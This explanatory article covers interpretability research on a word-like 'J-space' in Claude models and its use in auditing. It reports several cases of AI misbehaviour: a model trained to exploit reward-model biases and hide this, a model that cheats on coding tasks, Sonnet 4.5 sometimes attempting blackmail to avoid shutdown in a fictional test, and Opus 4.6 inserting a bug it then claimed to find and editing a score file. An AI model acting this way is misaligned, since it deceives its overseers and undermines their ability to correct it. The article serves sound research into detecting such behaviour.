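Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions that needed one unstated step. The new answer ranked first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

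The same replacement can also affect several kinds of reasoning. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the model gave the intended answer 40 percent of the time, rising to 53 percent when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between numbers worked worst.

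Other swaps changed some behaviour and left the rest alone, even when all of it depended on the same information.

| Swap | Behaviour that changed | Behaviour that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to French, for a Spanish passage | Naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, translating "hello" | Continuing the passage in Spanish, noticing a French sentence inserted into it |
| Line lengths in the forties to the sixties | Stating how many characters a line has | Deciding where to start a new line |

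In the second case, the model used the count while continuing the text, but number words were almost absent from the J-space. They appeared when someone asked the model for the count.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps in its activity.

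### What lies outside it

The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in any layer's activity. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

The part of a representation inside the J-space is smaller than the part outside, but it clearly matters more for reasoning. The researchers built a separate representation of the unstated step in each of 90 questions and split it into these two parts. The inside part was typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the outside part changed the answer 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space. However, variance doesn't measure computation, and no experiment in the paper measures how much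 of the computation bypasses the J-space.

Most SAE features also lie outside the J-space, and the main ones concern syntax and bookkeeping. If that is right, much of what an auditor would skip doesn't matter to the audit. But researchers judged what those features do from the kinds of labels that can mislead them elsewhere.

Some outside support has appeared since Shi and colleagues' review. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) report in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* also includes a small reproduction on an open model.

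### Tests on models with a known secret

The best way to test a method that explains only part of a model is to try it on a model with a known problem. At Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the software scoring its answers had biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Other researchers, who had not been told about this behavior, then tried to discover it.

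Amodei reports that several teams succeeded in an exercise of this kind, and that some made good use of interpretability tools. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, the winning teams used SAEs. Nobody had to understand the whole model, which is direct evidence against premise 5 as a general claim. However, the teams knew there was something to find. The secret also consisted entirely of familiar ideas, so the exercise tested the problem of having many concepts but not the problem of having concepts foreign to humans.

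Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens on the same model and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its answers. The words appeared even for questions unrelated to the hidden objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a version of the model without that objective, and the logit lens, an older tool, showed neither word.

In a second test, the researchers gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" at the start of its answers. These words were common in the cheating model and almost absent in a normal one. However, they were already common before the training in which the model learned to cheat, when it had only read documents about cheating, so they did not show what the model would do. On requests unrelated to coding, the researchers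 found no warning signs at any stage.

The researchers knew the secret in both cases and chose their words accordingly. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice "reward" in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

### Reading new models before release

A more realistic test uses a model that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional situation where it could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Before the model wrote anything, the lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

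In 180 attempts, the model never tried blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments about tests and make-believe. The share of attempts in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. It tried blackmail in 13 attempts, or about 7 percent, and still refused in the other 167, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

This is a good example of targeted understanding, because the researchers changed the directions for a few words and exposed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed. It also shows that a list of words is easy to misread. The model had "leverage" in its J-space when it went on to refuse, so a word's presence does not show whether the model is planning something, considering it or rejecting it.

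The paper includes several cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in code, then decided to insert one and claim to have found it. "Panic" appeared in the list as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it wrote any word related to deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the list included "manipulation". Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, its published safety report on that model, had already described a case in which the model ignored invented search results without saying why. For that case, the J-lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognised the results as a trick.

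These readings helped explain behaviour that people could already see in the transcripts. They are weaker evidence that the J-lens would find a problem nobody had noticed. The researchers also do not report how often similar words appear when a model is doing nothing wrong.

Amodei's 2027 target date for reliably detecting most problems is close, but the published results are well short of that goal. Auditors using an NLA found a hidden motive at most 15 percent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues call reading the J-space a useful addition to other methods, and do not claim it is enough on its own to monitor a model.

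In late 2026 the two programmes still have different aims, but their work has become more similar. The J-lens is the kind of simple tool that Nanda's team recommends, and it came from a group that had set out to map features and circuits. Auditors can use it to see which ideas are present in a model, but not how the model computed them.

### Whether the useful part can stay small

The J-space could make the number of concepts in a model matter much less. About 25 of its directions are strongly active at a time, and Dehaene and colleagues note that this probably overstates the number of separate ideas, since several words may describe one thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point. A model with a hundred times as many concepts might still use only a few at once for deliberate reasoning.

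Reading the words would be manageable too. At 25 words per token, a 2,000-token text would produce 50,000 words for one layer, about the length of a short novel. A computer could search these for warning signs and pass on the suspicious parts. This would take far less work than labelling every feature, though the searcher would still need to know which words are warning signs.

There is also reason to expect the J-space to last. A language model acts by producing words, so it is convenient for its parts to share intermediate results in a form close to words. But this may not hold for other kinds of AI. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. A model that designs molecules might then reason with representations that have no close counterpart in language.

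Even in a language model, the J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which a reader can put together. A concept that only the model uses has no word, so it might show up as a strange mixture of words or not at all. The researchers found some word lists they could not make sense of, and they don't know whether these were noise or real content they failed to recognise.

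Important behaviour may also bypass the J-space. The model chose where to break lines without it, and harmful behaviour might become just as automatic if training reinforced it often enough. A J-space reading with no warning signs would then be of little use in predicting what the model would do.

It is also unclear how the J-space changes as models get stronger. Swaps worked at least as well on the two larger Claude models as on the smallest. But all three models learned mainly from human text, and nobody has shown that any of them has many concepts that people lack.

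Later parts of a model amplify J-space directions unusually strongly, as one would expect if many circuits read them. In some layers, a small group of SAE features were amplified even more, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the J-lens captures only part of the model's real workspace. This suggests that researchers could look for foreign concepts that matter by searching for directions that many circuits read but no word matches. They could do this without knowing beforehand what the directions mean, and there might be few enough for people to study one by one.
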